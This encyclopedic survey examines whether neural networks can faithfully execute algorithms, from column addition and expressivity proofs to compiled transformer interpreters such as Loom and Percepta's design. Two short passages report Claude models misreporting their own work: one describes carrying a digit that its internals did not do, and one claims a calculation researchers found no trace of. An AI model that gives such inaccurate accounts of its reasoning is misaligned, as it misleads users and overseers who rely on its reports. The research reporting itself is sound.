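# Faithful execution of algorithms by neural networks

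## What it means for a network to execute an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that turns any permitted input into an output, step by step. A neural network is a mathematical model with many adjustable values, which a training procedure sets from examples. A correct algorithm gives the right result on every input it is meant for, while a network usually gives the right result on most inputs that resemble its training data. A network that executed an algorithm faithfully would produce the states that the algorithm prescribes on every permitted input. Researchers in machine learning and theoretical computer science study whether networks can do this. The question is older in cognitive science, since people also follow algorithms and have networks of neurons.

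### Column addition, step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* gives the school methods for adding, multiplying and dividing as familiar examples of algorithms, which are routine instructions that take no ingenuity to follow. To add 3,586 and 2,417, for example, the method starts at the right with a carry of 0. In each column, it adds the two digits and the carry, writes the last digit of the total, and carries 1 to the next column if the total is 10 or more.

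| Step | Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | units | 6, 7 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | tens | 8, 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 03 |
| 3 | hundreds | 5, 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 003 |
| 4 | thousands | 3, 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6003 |

After the thousands column no digits remain and the carry is 0, so the method halts with 6,003. (With a carry of 1 left over, it would first write a 1 in front.)

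The state is everything the algorithm must keep from one step to the next. For column addition, it consists of the two numbers, the position of the next column, the carry, and the answer digits so far, but not the totals of earlier columns. The step rule is the function that turns the current state into the next one. If a and b are the digits in a column and c is the incoming carry, the rule computes s = a + b + c, writes s mod 10 (the remainder after division by 10), sets the new carry to 1 if s ≥ 10 and to 0 otherwise, and moves one column left. The trace is the sequence of states from input to output.

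An algorithm can handle inputs of any length by reusing a fixed rule. In column addition, two digits and a carry can combine in only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 ways, so a table of 200 rows holds the entire rule for a column, and the same table works for numbers of any length.

An algorithm's definition also specifies which inputs it permits. Computer scientists state this as a precondition and pair it with a postcondition that describes the output. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) uses sorting as an example. The precondition might be that the input is a finite list of integers in memory that the algorithm can modify. The postcondition is that this memory then holds the same integers in ascending order.

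### Networks, transformers and written steps

A neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network an example and computes a loss, which grows as the output gets further from the right one. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more examples. If the trained network contains a rule for carrying digits in addition, the rule came from training rather than from a programmer, and finding it takes a separate investigation. Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies of its Claude models "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

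Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. In each layer, a mechanism called attention fetches information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then processes the result at each position. The transformer outputs a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the transformer again. Because the number of layers is fixed, the transformer can do only a fixed number of sequential steps per token.

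Addition is awkward for a network that writes its answer from left to right, because carries travel from right to left. The first digit of the answer to 3,586 + 2,417 is 6 rather than 5 only because the units column produces a carry. A network that answers straight away has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. It can instead use a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that it writes before its answer and can read back. If it writes "6 + 7 = 13, write 3, carry 1", the text holds the carry, and the network has to perform only one step at a time. Anyone can read a state that is written in the text, while a state that exists only in the activity of the network's units is much harder to recover.

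### Four meanings of "executes"

The claim that a network executes an algorithm can mean at least four things, each stricter than the one before:

- Test accuracy: the network gives right answers on test inputs like its training data.
- Exact answers: it gives right answers on every permitted input.
- Exact states: on every permitted input it also goes through the right intermediate states. This is faithful execution.
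- Same mechanism: the computation inside the network has the same parts as the algorithm, and they do the same work.

Philosophers of mind long ago distinguished programs that give the same answers from programs that also reach them through the same steps. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. "Repeat the input" fits all five observations, but the computer returns 126 for 6 because its rule is (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. A second program might end with + (2n − n) instead of + n. The two programs are weakly equivalent because they always give the same answers. Strong equivalence also requires their intermediate states to correspond one to one and in the same order, which they don't here.

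A network can have high test accuracy without always giving exact answers. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that adds numbers with 99% accuracy. It handled simple carries well, but *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that it failed when a carry had to cascade through two or more columns. For 555 + 446, it gave 0901 instead of 1001. The same error would turn 3,586 + 2,417 into 5,903 instead of 6,003.

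In the later study, Quirke and colleagues trained larger networks and examined their internals to work out a method that gives exact answers without the states of column addition. The method works from the left and labels each column by its two digits alone: 0 if they sum to 8 or less and so cannot produce a carry, 1 if they sum to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to exactly 9. The school method has no such uncertain state. A column marked U takes its value from the column to its right. (In the units column, a sum of 9 counts as 0 because no carry can come in.) In 3,586 + 2,417, the labels from the left are 0, U, U, 1. The 1 in the units column settles both uncertain columns, so a carry reaches the thousands and the method can write the leading 6 first. The method is proven correct for every pair of numbers, but the evidence for the networks is a very low error rate: 29 of the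 46 got fewer than 10 questions wrong out of a million.

A model that writes out its steps can also give a right answer after wrong intermediate states. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on synthetic school word problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems had at most 15 operations and always came with valid traces. On the hardest test problems, which had well over 15 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had sound grammar and arithmetic, but a step used the wrong quantities. The checker would reject a step that used the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, even if both were 21.

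The same team trained other models on traces that belonged to different problems. These models never produced a valid trace but still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. Much of that success came from short problems. At 15 operations, accuracy was down to 20%, not far above the roughly 15% a model would score by always answering zero. So a model can produce a bad trace and still answer an easy problem correctly, but these models were not solving the long ones. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) had found in *Beyond Semantics* that transformers trained only on correct records of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, could likewise write an invalid search and then a correct path through a maze.

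A network could produce exactly the same states as an algorithm without using the same mechanism. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so a network could in principle store the complete trace of each in a table, carries included. It would reproduce every state on every permitted input without ever working out a carry from two digits. (For five-digit numbers there are ten billion sums, far too many to store in the networks of Quirke and colleagues, which have about ten million weights.) Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a less artificial case, though only for a single sum. When asked how it got 36 + 59 = 95, the model described carrying the 1, but the researchers found two paths working in parallel inside it, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

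*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) analyzes a small transformer whose mechanism comes closest to matching column addition. The transformer's first layer mostly adds the digits in each position. In the second, attention determines which positions need a carried one, and the final stage adds it. Even here, whether the two match depends on the level of detail. Column addition requires that 6 and 7 make 13 but doesn't specify how to compute the sum, and a transformer layer processes all the columns at once, whereas a person works through them one by one.

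### Why 99% is a different kind of result

A network that is 99% accurate differs in kind from one that is exact, as György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. Ordinary training aims for a low average loss, E[ℓ(x)], where x is an input drawn from some distribution and ℓ(x) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Exact learning, a notion they take from Dana Angluin (1988), aims for a low worst-case loss, the supremum of ℓ(x) over all permitted x. A network with 99% accuracy has an average loss of 0.01 and a worst-case loss of 1. At 99.9999% accuracy, the average loss falls to 0.000001, but the worst-case loss stays at 1 until the network answers every permitted input correctly.

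The average also depends on how the inputs are chosen. A network's errors can be concentrated on certain inputs, as the one-layer adder's were on sums with cascading carries. The longest cascades occur in about 3 of every 10,000 random ten-digit sums, so roughly three out of four tests with 1,000 random sums would contain none of them. A user whose work produces such sums would see the failure constantly. As György and colleagues point out, doing well in the worst case means doing well under every possible distribution of inputs, and no fixed set of benchmarks can establish that. Even a low error rate leaves many wrong answers when the input space is large: one error in 100,000 amounts to 100,000 wrong answers over the ten billion five-digit sums. Small error rates also grow over a long run, where each step starts from the result of the last.

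György and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems reason unreliably because they are trained statistically, so researchers should make exactness the goal. This argument is more open to dispute, because many of the failures they list come from models that have since been surpassed, and they grant that newer models often fix the reported problems. They also accept that exactness makes no sense for tasks such as image recognition, where only the data define the right answer. The distinction still applies to addition, however good models get, because every input has a right answer.

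No physical machine can meet the standard of being correct on every input. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but a desktop computer has finite memory and will run out if the numbers are long enough. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited time and storage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some functions that such a machine can compute may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A fair standard for a network is therefore the one people apply to desktop programs, which is to be correct on every input up to a stated size. Beyond that size, a well-written program stops with an error message, while a network will often return a plausible wrong number.

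### A separate question about written reasoning

Researchers who study language models also call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reports what actually drove the model's answer. Faithful execution concerns whether the network's states are the ones the algorithm prescribes, wherever the network holds them. Comparing written steps with an algorithm cannot show whether those steps drove the answer, and Puduppully and colleagues say that their experiments leave this question open. A network can have either property without the other. A network with stored traces would write flawless carries that had nothing to do with how it found the answer. If a network dropped a carry and its written steps showed the error, it would be accurately reporting a faulty run. Anthropic found that Claude, when asked to compute the cosine of a large number, sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that researchers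 could find no evidence of inside the model.

### Why anyone wants a network to do this

Ordinary computers already run algorithms perfectly, but Veličković and Blundell saw a reason to have neural networks execute them too, which is that algorithms and networks have opposite strengths. An algorithm comes with guarantees, but only for inputs that satisfy its precondition, which real-world data seldom do. They cite a 1955 study of railway networks by Harris and Ross, who had to reduce each stretch of track to a single capacity figure before any method could find the bottleneck, and who called estimating those figures "to a considerable extent, an art". If a figure is wrong, the algorithm correctly solves the wrong problem. A neural network can take in raw, noisy data, such as live traffic reports, but it isn't guaranteed to work for all problem sizes, or even for all inputs of one size.

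Neural algorithmic reasoning tries to combine algorithms with neural networks. Designers first train three networks in sequence on synthetic inputs: an encoder f, a processor P and a decoder g, so that g(P(f(x))) is close to A(x), the output of the algorithm A. The processor is often a graph neural network, whose units sit on the nodes of a graph and update by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The designers then freeze the processor and replace the encoder and decoder with new ones that learn to handle raw data. The processor works on long lists of numbers throughout, so the designers don't have to reduce a railway line, for example, to a single number. But training only makes the average error small, and A's guarantee carries over to the processor only if it matches A on every permitted input.

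In The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* (2023), Veličković recalls a reviewer telling him, "I am just not sure that this research should even exist." He concedes that a network imitating an algorithm can never execute it better than the algorithm itself, but he responds with cases where running the algorithm is impossible or too slow. In one, he and his colleagues trained a graph neural network to configure computer networks, which is usually done with slow exact solvers. The network was more than 490 times faster than the previous best method for some configurations, and it satisfied over 90% of the constraints on average. An engineer can use its output after checking it, but the missed constraints are a problem if it runs unattended.

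## Which algorithms a network can represent exactly

Theorists often ask whether any choice of weights would make a network carry out a given algorithm exactly, leaving aside whether training would find those weights. The answer depends largely on where the network can store its state. A network has a fixed number of units, so it needs unlimited storage elsewhere to simulate a Turing machine's endless tape. In the main proofs, this storage is either in the digits of a single number or in the text that the network outputs.

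### A stack inside one number

A recurrent network feeds the outputs of its units back in as inputs at the next step, so it can run for as long as an algorithm needs. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that such networks can simulate every Turing machine. Each unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function σ(x), which is 0 for x below 0, 1 for x above 1, and x in between. The weights and activations are fractions with no limit on their digits.

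A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape can be split at the head and stored as two stacks, lists in which only the top symbol is accessible. When the head moves right, one symbol is removed from the right-hand stack and another is added to the left-hand one. A network can therefore simulate the machine if it can operate two stacks and apply a finite table of rules.

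Siegelmann and Sontag store each stack as one number q in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1, and the first digit after the point is the top of the stack. If I is the symbol in question, the operations are:

- Push: q becomes q/4 + I/2 + 1/4.
- Pop: q becomes 4q − 2I − 1.
- Read the top symbol: σ(4q − 2).
- Test for an empty stack: σ(4q), which is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise.

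| Operation | Calculation | New q | In base 4 | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | empty |
| Push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Push 0 | 0.75/4 + 1/4 | 0.4375 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |
| Push 1 | 0.4375/4 + 3/4 | 0.859375 | 0.313 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Pop 1 | 4 × 0.859375 − 3 | 0.4375 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |

Before the pop, reading the top gives σ(1.4375) = 1, which is correct. One unit can read the top because the encoding leaves a gap: a stack with 0 on top always has a value below 0.5, and a stack with 1 on top always has a value of at least 0.75. In ordinary binary, a 0 followed by many 1s is almost the same number as a 1 followed by many 0s, so no fixed unit could separate them in every case.

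The network must also choose between operations. Siegelmann and Sontag do this using only sums of activations, although Jordan Pollack had conjectured that it requires units that multiply activations together. They use a control signal c, which is 1 to pop the stack and 0 to leave it unchanged, and compute σ(σ(4q − 2I + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)). If c is 0, the first inner term is 0 and the result is q. If c is 1, the second inner term is 0 and the result is 4q − 2I − 1, the value of the stack after the pop.

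The simulation takes about four network steps per machine step, plus time to read the input. A single network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal machine, which can run any program supplied as input. But each stack symbol takes up two binary digits of q. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so it can hold only 26 symbols exactly, but the proof needs stacks that can grow to any height.

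### What noise leaves

Popping multiplies q and any error in it by 4. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four pops, more than the 0.25 gap between a top 0 and a top 1. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998) that a better encoding would not help. They considered networks that add a little random noise at every step and must give the right answer with a probability fixed above one half. Under mild conditions on the noise, however small it is, these networks can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Roughly, the activations lie in a bounded range and noise blurs neighbouring values together, so only finitely many values remain distinguishable.

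A finite automaton can do column addition if the columns arrive one at a time from the right, because it only has to store a carry of 0 or 1. It cannot check whether brackets match if they can be nested to any depth.

Some kinds of noise limit networks more severely. In 1999 Maass and Sontag showed that a network with Gaussian noise, which is usually small but has no upper limit, cannot even simulate every finite automaton. It can only perform tasks whose answer depends on a fixed number of the latest symbols. This rules out tracking the carry in addition, since a run of columns that each sum to 9 can pass a carry along from any distance.

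Discrete, well-separated states tolerate noise much better in practice. Suppose a unit stores the carry as 0 or 1 and the next step applies σ(4x − 1.5). Anything below 0.375 becomes exactly 0 and anything above 0.625 becomes exactly 1, so a carry that has drifted to 0.8 returns to 1 before the error can grow. If the noise always stays below 0.375, the carry stays correct for a run of any length. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it removes this guarantee, but errors can still be very rare. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise pushes a stored 1 below 0.625 about once in 11,000 steps. With a standard deviation of 0.05, this happens about once in 30 trillion steps.

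Digital computers protect their bits in the same way, with well-separated voltages. Most neural networks run on digital computers, so rounding matters more to them than random noise. The same is true of compiled networks, whose weights come from a program instead of training. Fixed precision also limits the network to a finite number of states (2^16,928 if each of the 1,058 units holds 16 bits), so it is formally a finite automaton. It needs storage outside its units to compute anything a finite automaton cannot.

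### One pass through a transformer

Transformers are also limited to a fixed number of sequential steps per token. Theorists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of gates that each output one bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. The circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more of their inputs are 1 than 0. A majority gate can take the whole input, so TC0 circuits are good at counting and comparing, but their fixed depth rules out long chains of steps that depend on each other.

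*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass if the precision of its numbers, in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The paper links this limit to the parallelism that makes transformers suitable for large-scale training, and suggests that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. More precision doesn't seem to remove the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond any practical use.

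A lot of arithmetic fits within TC0. In column addition, a circuit can find every carry at once from the column sums instead of passing the carry along. Quirke and colleagues found a similar method in their transformers. Multiplication, division and sorting are also in TC0.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't compose permutations of five items in one pass for lists of every length. The task is like tracking five cups in a row through a list of rearrangements and giving their final order. There are only 120 possible orders and 120 possible rearrangements, so a table of 14,400 rows contains the entire step rule. But the order of the instructions matters. With three cups ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in reverse order gives CAB. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC1,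 a class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With four cups or fewer, TC0 circuits are enough. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the five-cup problem in one pass for every list length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, contrary to the standard conjecture.

The limit applies to handling lists of every length, and it implies little about any particular list. A network could compose neighbouring instructions in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions and 20 for a million. A transformer with a few dozen layers could therefore, in principle, handle very long lists in one pass, so failures on short lists need another explanation.

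The conjecture remains unproved. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still described it as open on 10 August 2026. As of 7 October, none of the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) separated the two classes. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result is about circuits that add and multiply numbers, and Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

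Even much weaker statements are hard to prove. Slides by Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list as a major open problem whether TC0 circuits can solve everything in NEXP, a much larger class that contains NC1. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would show that they cannot. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026), by the same three researchers, improved on a decade-old bound for threshold circuits with only two layers.

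Measured in wires, known lower bounds seem surprisingly close to what would prove the conjecture. A circuit of depth d that decides whether n bits contain an odd number of 1s needs about n^(1 + c^−d) wires, with c ≈ 2.41, which is n^1.07 at depth 3. According to *TC0 wires*, a bound of this form for every c above 1, on a problem as hard as the five-cups problem, would prove the conjecture.

### More steps from writing or looping

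A chain of thought gets around the limit by adding passes. A model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, so each pass has to look up only one row of the table. A loop also adds steps by applying the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. The number of repetitions the pairing method needs for the cups would grow with the logarithm of the list's length. Unlike a chain of thought, which gains storage with every token, a loop keeps its state in the activations at the existing positions.

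*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) notes that a transformer cannot solve some problems, such as deciding whether one point in a directed graph is reachable from another, if the number of intermediate steps it writes grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. This result assumes L ≠ NL, an unproved conjecture.

With no cap on the number of steps, transformers can simulate Turing machines. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) credits the fundamental proof to Pérez and colleagues (2021). Their transformer writes one entry for each step of the machine, containing the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which the head moves. It never writes out the tape, so it reconstructs the symbol under the head from these entries. Attention averages the earlier moves, counting right as 1 and left as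 −1. After the moves right, right, left, right, the average is 1/2, and multiplying by the four steps puts the head two cells to the right of its start. Attention then finds the last time the head was on that cell and retrieves what the machine wrote there. The proof assumes exact fractions, a context that grows with every step, and hard attention, which puts all its weight on the best match.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) adapted this method to the decoder-only transformers used for most language models. The numbers in these transformers need only logarithmically many bits, but the context still grows with the run, and attention must still put all its weight on the best matches, divided equally among ties. Merrill and Sabharwal also change the architecture slightly so that a position can attend only to earlier positions, not itself, and each layer can select part of its input before normalizing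 it. With a polynomial number of written steps, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time.

Many constructions in this literature mark position i with the number 1/i. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* counts this as logarithmic precision in its comparison of earlier proofs, even where a proof sets no explicit bound on the rounding error. A 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits stops reliably separating neighbouring values of 1/i somewhere between positions 1,000 and 2,000, which is short for a chain of thought.

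Li and Wang, in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), use a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits per parameter, whatever the length of the input. It simulates a Post machine, which has a finite table of rules and a queue. The machine reads symbols from the front of the queue and adds new ones at the back. The transformer's context window works much like the queue, since new tokens join at one end and the oldest drop out at the other. The queue's contents cycle through the window, and attention has to fetch the oldest token.

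The window then has to be only as long as the tape, whereas earlier proofs needed a window as long as the run. Li and Wang show that a network with a window of length proportional to s can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. To simulate a machine that takes a million steps on 1,000 cells, the network would need a window of roughly 1,000 tokens. However, it would have to write more tokens, because the whole tape may have to pass through the queue for a single machine step. The same run could take a billion tokens, nearly all of them copies of unchanged cells, and one copying error could corrupt everything after it.

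These transformers can run different algorithms with the same weights. If Li and Wang's transformer simulates a universal machine, its prompt can contain the description of any other machine and that machine's input. *Ask, and it shall be given* also constructs a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

### Attention that blurs

Real transformers use softmax attention, which never puts all its weight on one position. It gives position i the weight exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is a score for how well that position matches what the network is looking for. Suppose the right position scores 5 points higher than every other position. Its weight is then e⁵ / (e⁵ + m), where m is the number of other positions:

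| Other positions | Weight on the right one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |

If the right position holds a 1 and the others hold 0, the network retrieves 0.94 in the shortest case and 0.015 in the longest. A later layer that rounds to the nearest whole number recovers the 1 if there are at most 148 other positions, and outputs 0 if there are more.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) was the first paper to prove that this blurring is unavoidable when the scores stay within fixed bounds, because every weight then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of positions n grows. Earlier researchers had seen the pattern in transformers trained to execute algorithms or look up items by position, but had not rigorously traced it to softmax. The paper also suggests adjusting softmax's temperature, a number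 that divides the scores, to sharpen attention on longer inputs, which helps in experiments but does not remove the cause.

For any fixed maximum length, softmax attention can focus on the right position if the scores are large enough. To keep 90% of the weight on that position among m others, its score must exceed theirs by ln(9m), which is only about 16 for a million positions. A single set of weights with bounded scores therefore cannot retrieve sharply at every length, but softmax allows exact lookup up to any stated size, which is also the standard for ordinary programs on finite computers.

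### From possible weights to trained ones

A proof that no suitable weights exist applies to every trained network of that kind, but a proof that they do exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. *Ask, and it shall be given* acknowledges that its transformer's existence doesn't mean that a transformer would learn the simulation. Siegelmann and Sontag's stack illustrates how exact the weights may have to be. If training arrived at 4.01 instead of 4 for the multiplier in the pop operation, the error on a tall stack would exceed the 0.25 gap by the fourth pop. A design that rounds its state at every step tolerates much larger errors, but ordinary training rewards right answers on the examples and doesn't specifically favour such a design.

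Some results partly connect what networks can represent with what they learn. Researchers have proved that one trained language model can simulate a universal machine, and theorists use a small programming language called C-RASP to predict which algorithms will carry over to longer inputs. But training can fail to find even simple solutions. Finding the smallest number in a list takes little more than sharp attention, and suitable weights exist for any chosen maximum length. But Veličković and colleagues point out that language models struggled to do this reliably on inputs larger than those seen in training, even though attention heads found in such models always looked sharp on inputs like the training data.

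## Writing an algorithm directly into the weights

A compiler can sometimes calculate the right weights from the algorithm, in cases where training might miss them. The compiled network runs on the same software and hardware as a trained one.

Transformers have convenient parts for this. At each position, a transformer keeps a hidden vector, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The compiler reserves places in this list for the algorithm's variables. Attention fetches the next step's inputs from other positions. The feed-forward layers, the small networks that follow attention, apply the algorithm's rule for that step. For longer runs, the designer adds a loop or lets the network write out its state.

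### From RASP to looped computers

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. For example, a RASP program can reverse a word of n letters by making position i attend to position n + 1 − i and copy the letter there. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. According to the 2026 survey *The New Compiler Stack*, such compilers still handle only small programs and a limited variety of operations.

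*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) constructs a single network that acts as a processor. Its input contains both the program and the memory, so the same weights can run different programs. The processor's one instruction, SUBLEQ, subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a different instruction if the result is zero or negative. With enough memory, programs made only of this instruction can compute anything a Turing machine can.

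*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the design to 22 instructions. It uses 8 layers, two fewer than Giannou and colleagues' released code uses for SUBLEQ alone, and comes with a compiler for a subset of C.

### One instruction, layer by layer

Loom's whole state is a table of 155 rows and 1,024 columns. In the default version, 32 columns are working space, 64 are memory cells that each hold an 8-bit integer, and 928 hold instructions. Every bit is stored as −1 or +1. Each column includes its own 10-bit address, and the working space includes a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. One pass through the eight layers executes one instruction, and the passes repeat until the program counter reaches 0.

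Suppose the next instruction is a SUBLEQ that subtracts cell a, which holds 3, from cell b, which holds 6:

1. Layer 1 fetches the instruction. Attention compares the program counter with every column's address. The right column scores 10, and a column whose address differs in one bit scores 8. Loom multiplies scores by 10 before the softmax, so such a column gets only about two billionths of the right one's weight. The working column matches its own counter equally well, which halves the strength of the fetched bits, and the feed-forward part of the layer restores them to −1 and +1.
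2. Layers 2 and 3 use the addresses in the instruction to fetch 3 and 6, place them in two registers and round their bits.
3. Layer 4 subtracts.
4. Layer 5 writes the result, 3, to cell b.
5. Layers 6 and 7 set the program counter. The result is positive, so the counter goes up by 1. With a result of zero or less, it would take the jump address instead.
6. Layer 8 rounds the memory and the program counter. Any value within 0.1 of −1 or +1 becomes exactly −1 or +1, so small errors cannot build up from one instruction to the next.

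The subtraction in layer 4 uses units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any whole number t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 if t is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Two units can therefore test exactly whether a whole number is at least 0, and each bit of the result takes three such tests. To find the bit with place value P, the layer ignores all higher bits of both numbers and takes the difference D between what remains. The bit is 1 if D lies between −P and −1 or between P and 2P − 1.

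| Place value P | What remains of 6 | What remains of 3 | D | Result bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The result is 011 in binary, or 3. The layer finds every bit at the same time, so it never has to pass a borrow from one column to the next. Turkcan proved the method correct for any number of bits and also checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The other instructions reuse this subtractor with different inputs. To add b, for example, Loom subtracts −b.

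Programs for Loom include a bubble sort, a playable Snake game that takes about 84 instructions per frame, and a Sudoku solver of 284 instructions. Its instructions have preconditions, though. For example, FIND returns the address of the cell that holds a given value. If two cells hold that value, attention blends their addresses and the result is meaningless. The compiler assumes this never happens but doesn't check.

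### An address in two numbers

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that the company Percepta built to interpret WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C compilers can target. Unlike Loom, it has no table to overwrite, so it writes out a trace and works out the current state from what it has already written. To compute 3 + 5, it writes 3 and 5, noting after each that the stack has grown by one. It then writes 8 and notes that the stack has shrunk by one. Attention recovers the stack's height from these notes the same way the transformer of Pérez and colleagues tracks the position of its tape head.

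Reading a stored value requires an address lookup. Loom uses ten numbers for an address, whereas Percepta's transformer uses two. A value at address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a step that needs address i sends out the query (i, 1). Attention multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products, which gives the score

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

The first term is the same for every key, so the winner is the address with the smallest (i − j)². That is 0 at the right address and at least 1 at every other. For i = 5, the scores are:

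| Address j | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 |

*How Transformer Weights Become a Computer*, an explainer of the design, gives the key in this form. A copy of Tzamos's post omits the minus sign, but with +j² the largest address would always score highest.

The right address scores at least 1 higher than any other, however large the memory is. Percepta's transformer uses hard attention, so a margin of 1 is enough. Softmax would put about 56% of its weight on the right address in a large memory, or 99.99% if all scores were multiplied by 10. Neither figure falls as the memory grows, because distant addresses score too low to matter. Veličković and colleagues proved that softmax must spread its weight more thinly as the number of items grows, but their proof doesn't apply here because it assumes bounded scores, and these scores grow with the square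 of the address.

A program usually writes to the same address more than once. The resulting entries all have the same key, and hard attention averages ties, so the lookup also needs a way to select the newest entry. A designer could give later entries a small bonus, as long as it always stays below 1.

### Where rounding breaks the lookup

The squares in these keys soon become large enough that computers round them. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) explain in *LM2* that bfloat16 represents every integer from −256 to 256 exactly. Beyond that range, it rounds some integers. Since 16² = 256, the keys are exact up to address 16.

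Address 17 requires the number 289, which bfloat16 rounds to 288. When a step reads address 16, that address scores 512 − 256 = 256. Address 17 should score 544 − 289 = 255, but the rounding raises its score to 256. The two addresses tie, so hard attention returns the average of their contents. In float32, a 32-bit format, addresses 4,096 and 4,097 tie for the same reason.

| Format | Every integer exact up to | Last safe address |
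|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 256 | 16 |
| float32 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| float64 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | about 95 million |

Binary addresses avoid the problem. With a million addresses, each one needs 20 numbers instead of 2, but no score exceeds 20 and a wrong address always scores at least 2 below the correct one. Bfloat16 represents such small integers exactly.

### Percepta's fast interpreter

Percepta limits each key and query to two numbers to make attention faster. Standard attention compares each query with every earlier key, so the work per token grows with the length of the trace. A key made of two numbers is a point in a plane, and a query is a direction. The key with the highest score is the point furthest in that direction, which always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. A program can store the hull in order and search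 it in time that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Over a run of a million tokens, a standard attention head makes about 500 billion comparisons, while the hull search needs roughly 20 million.

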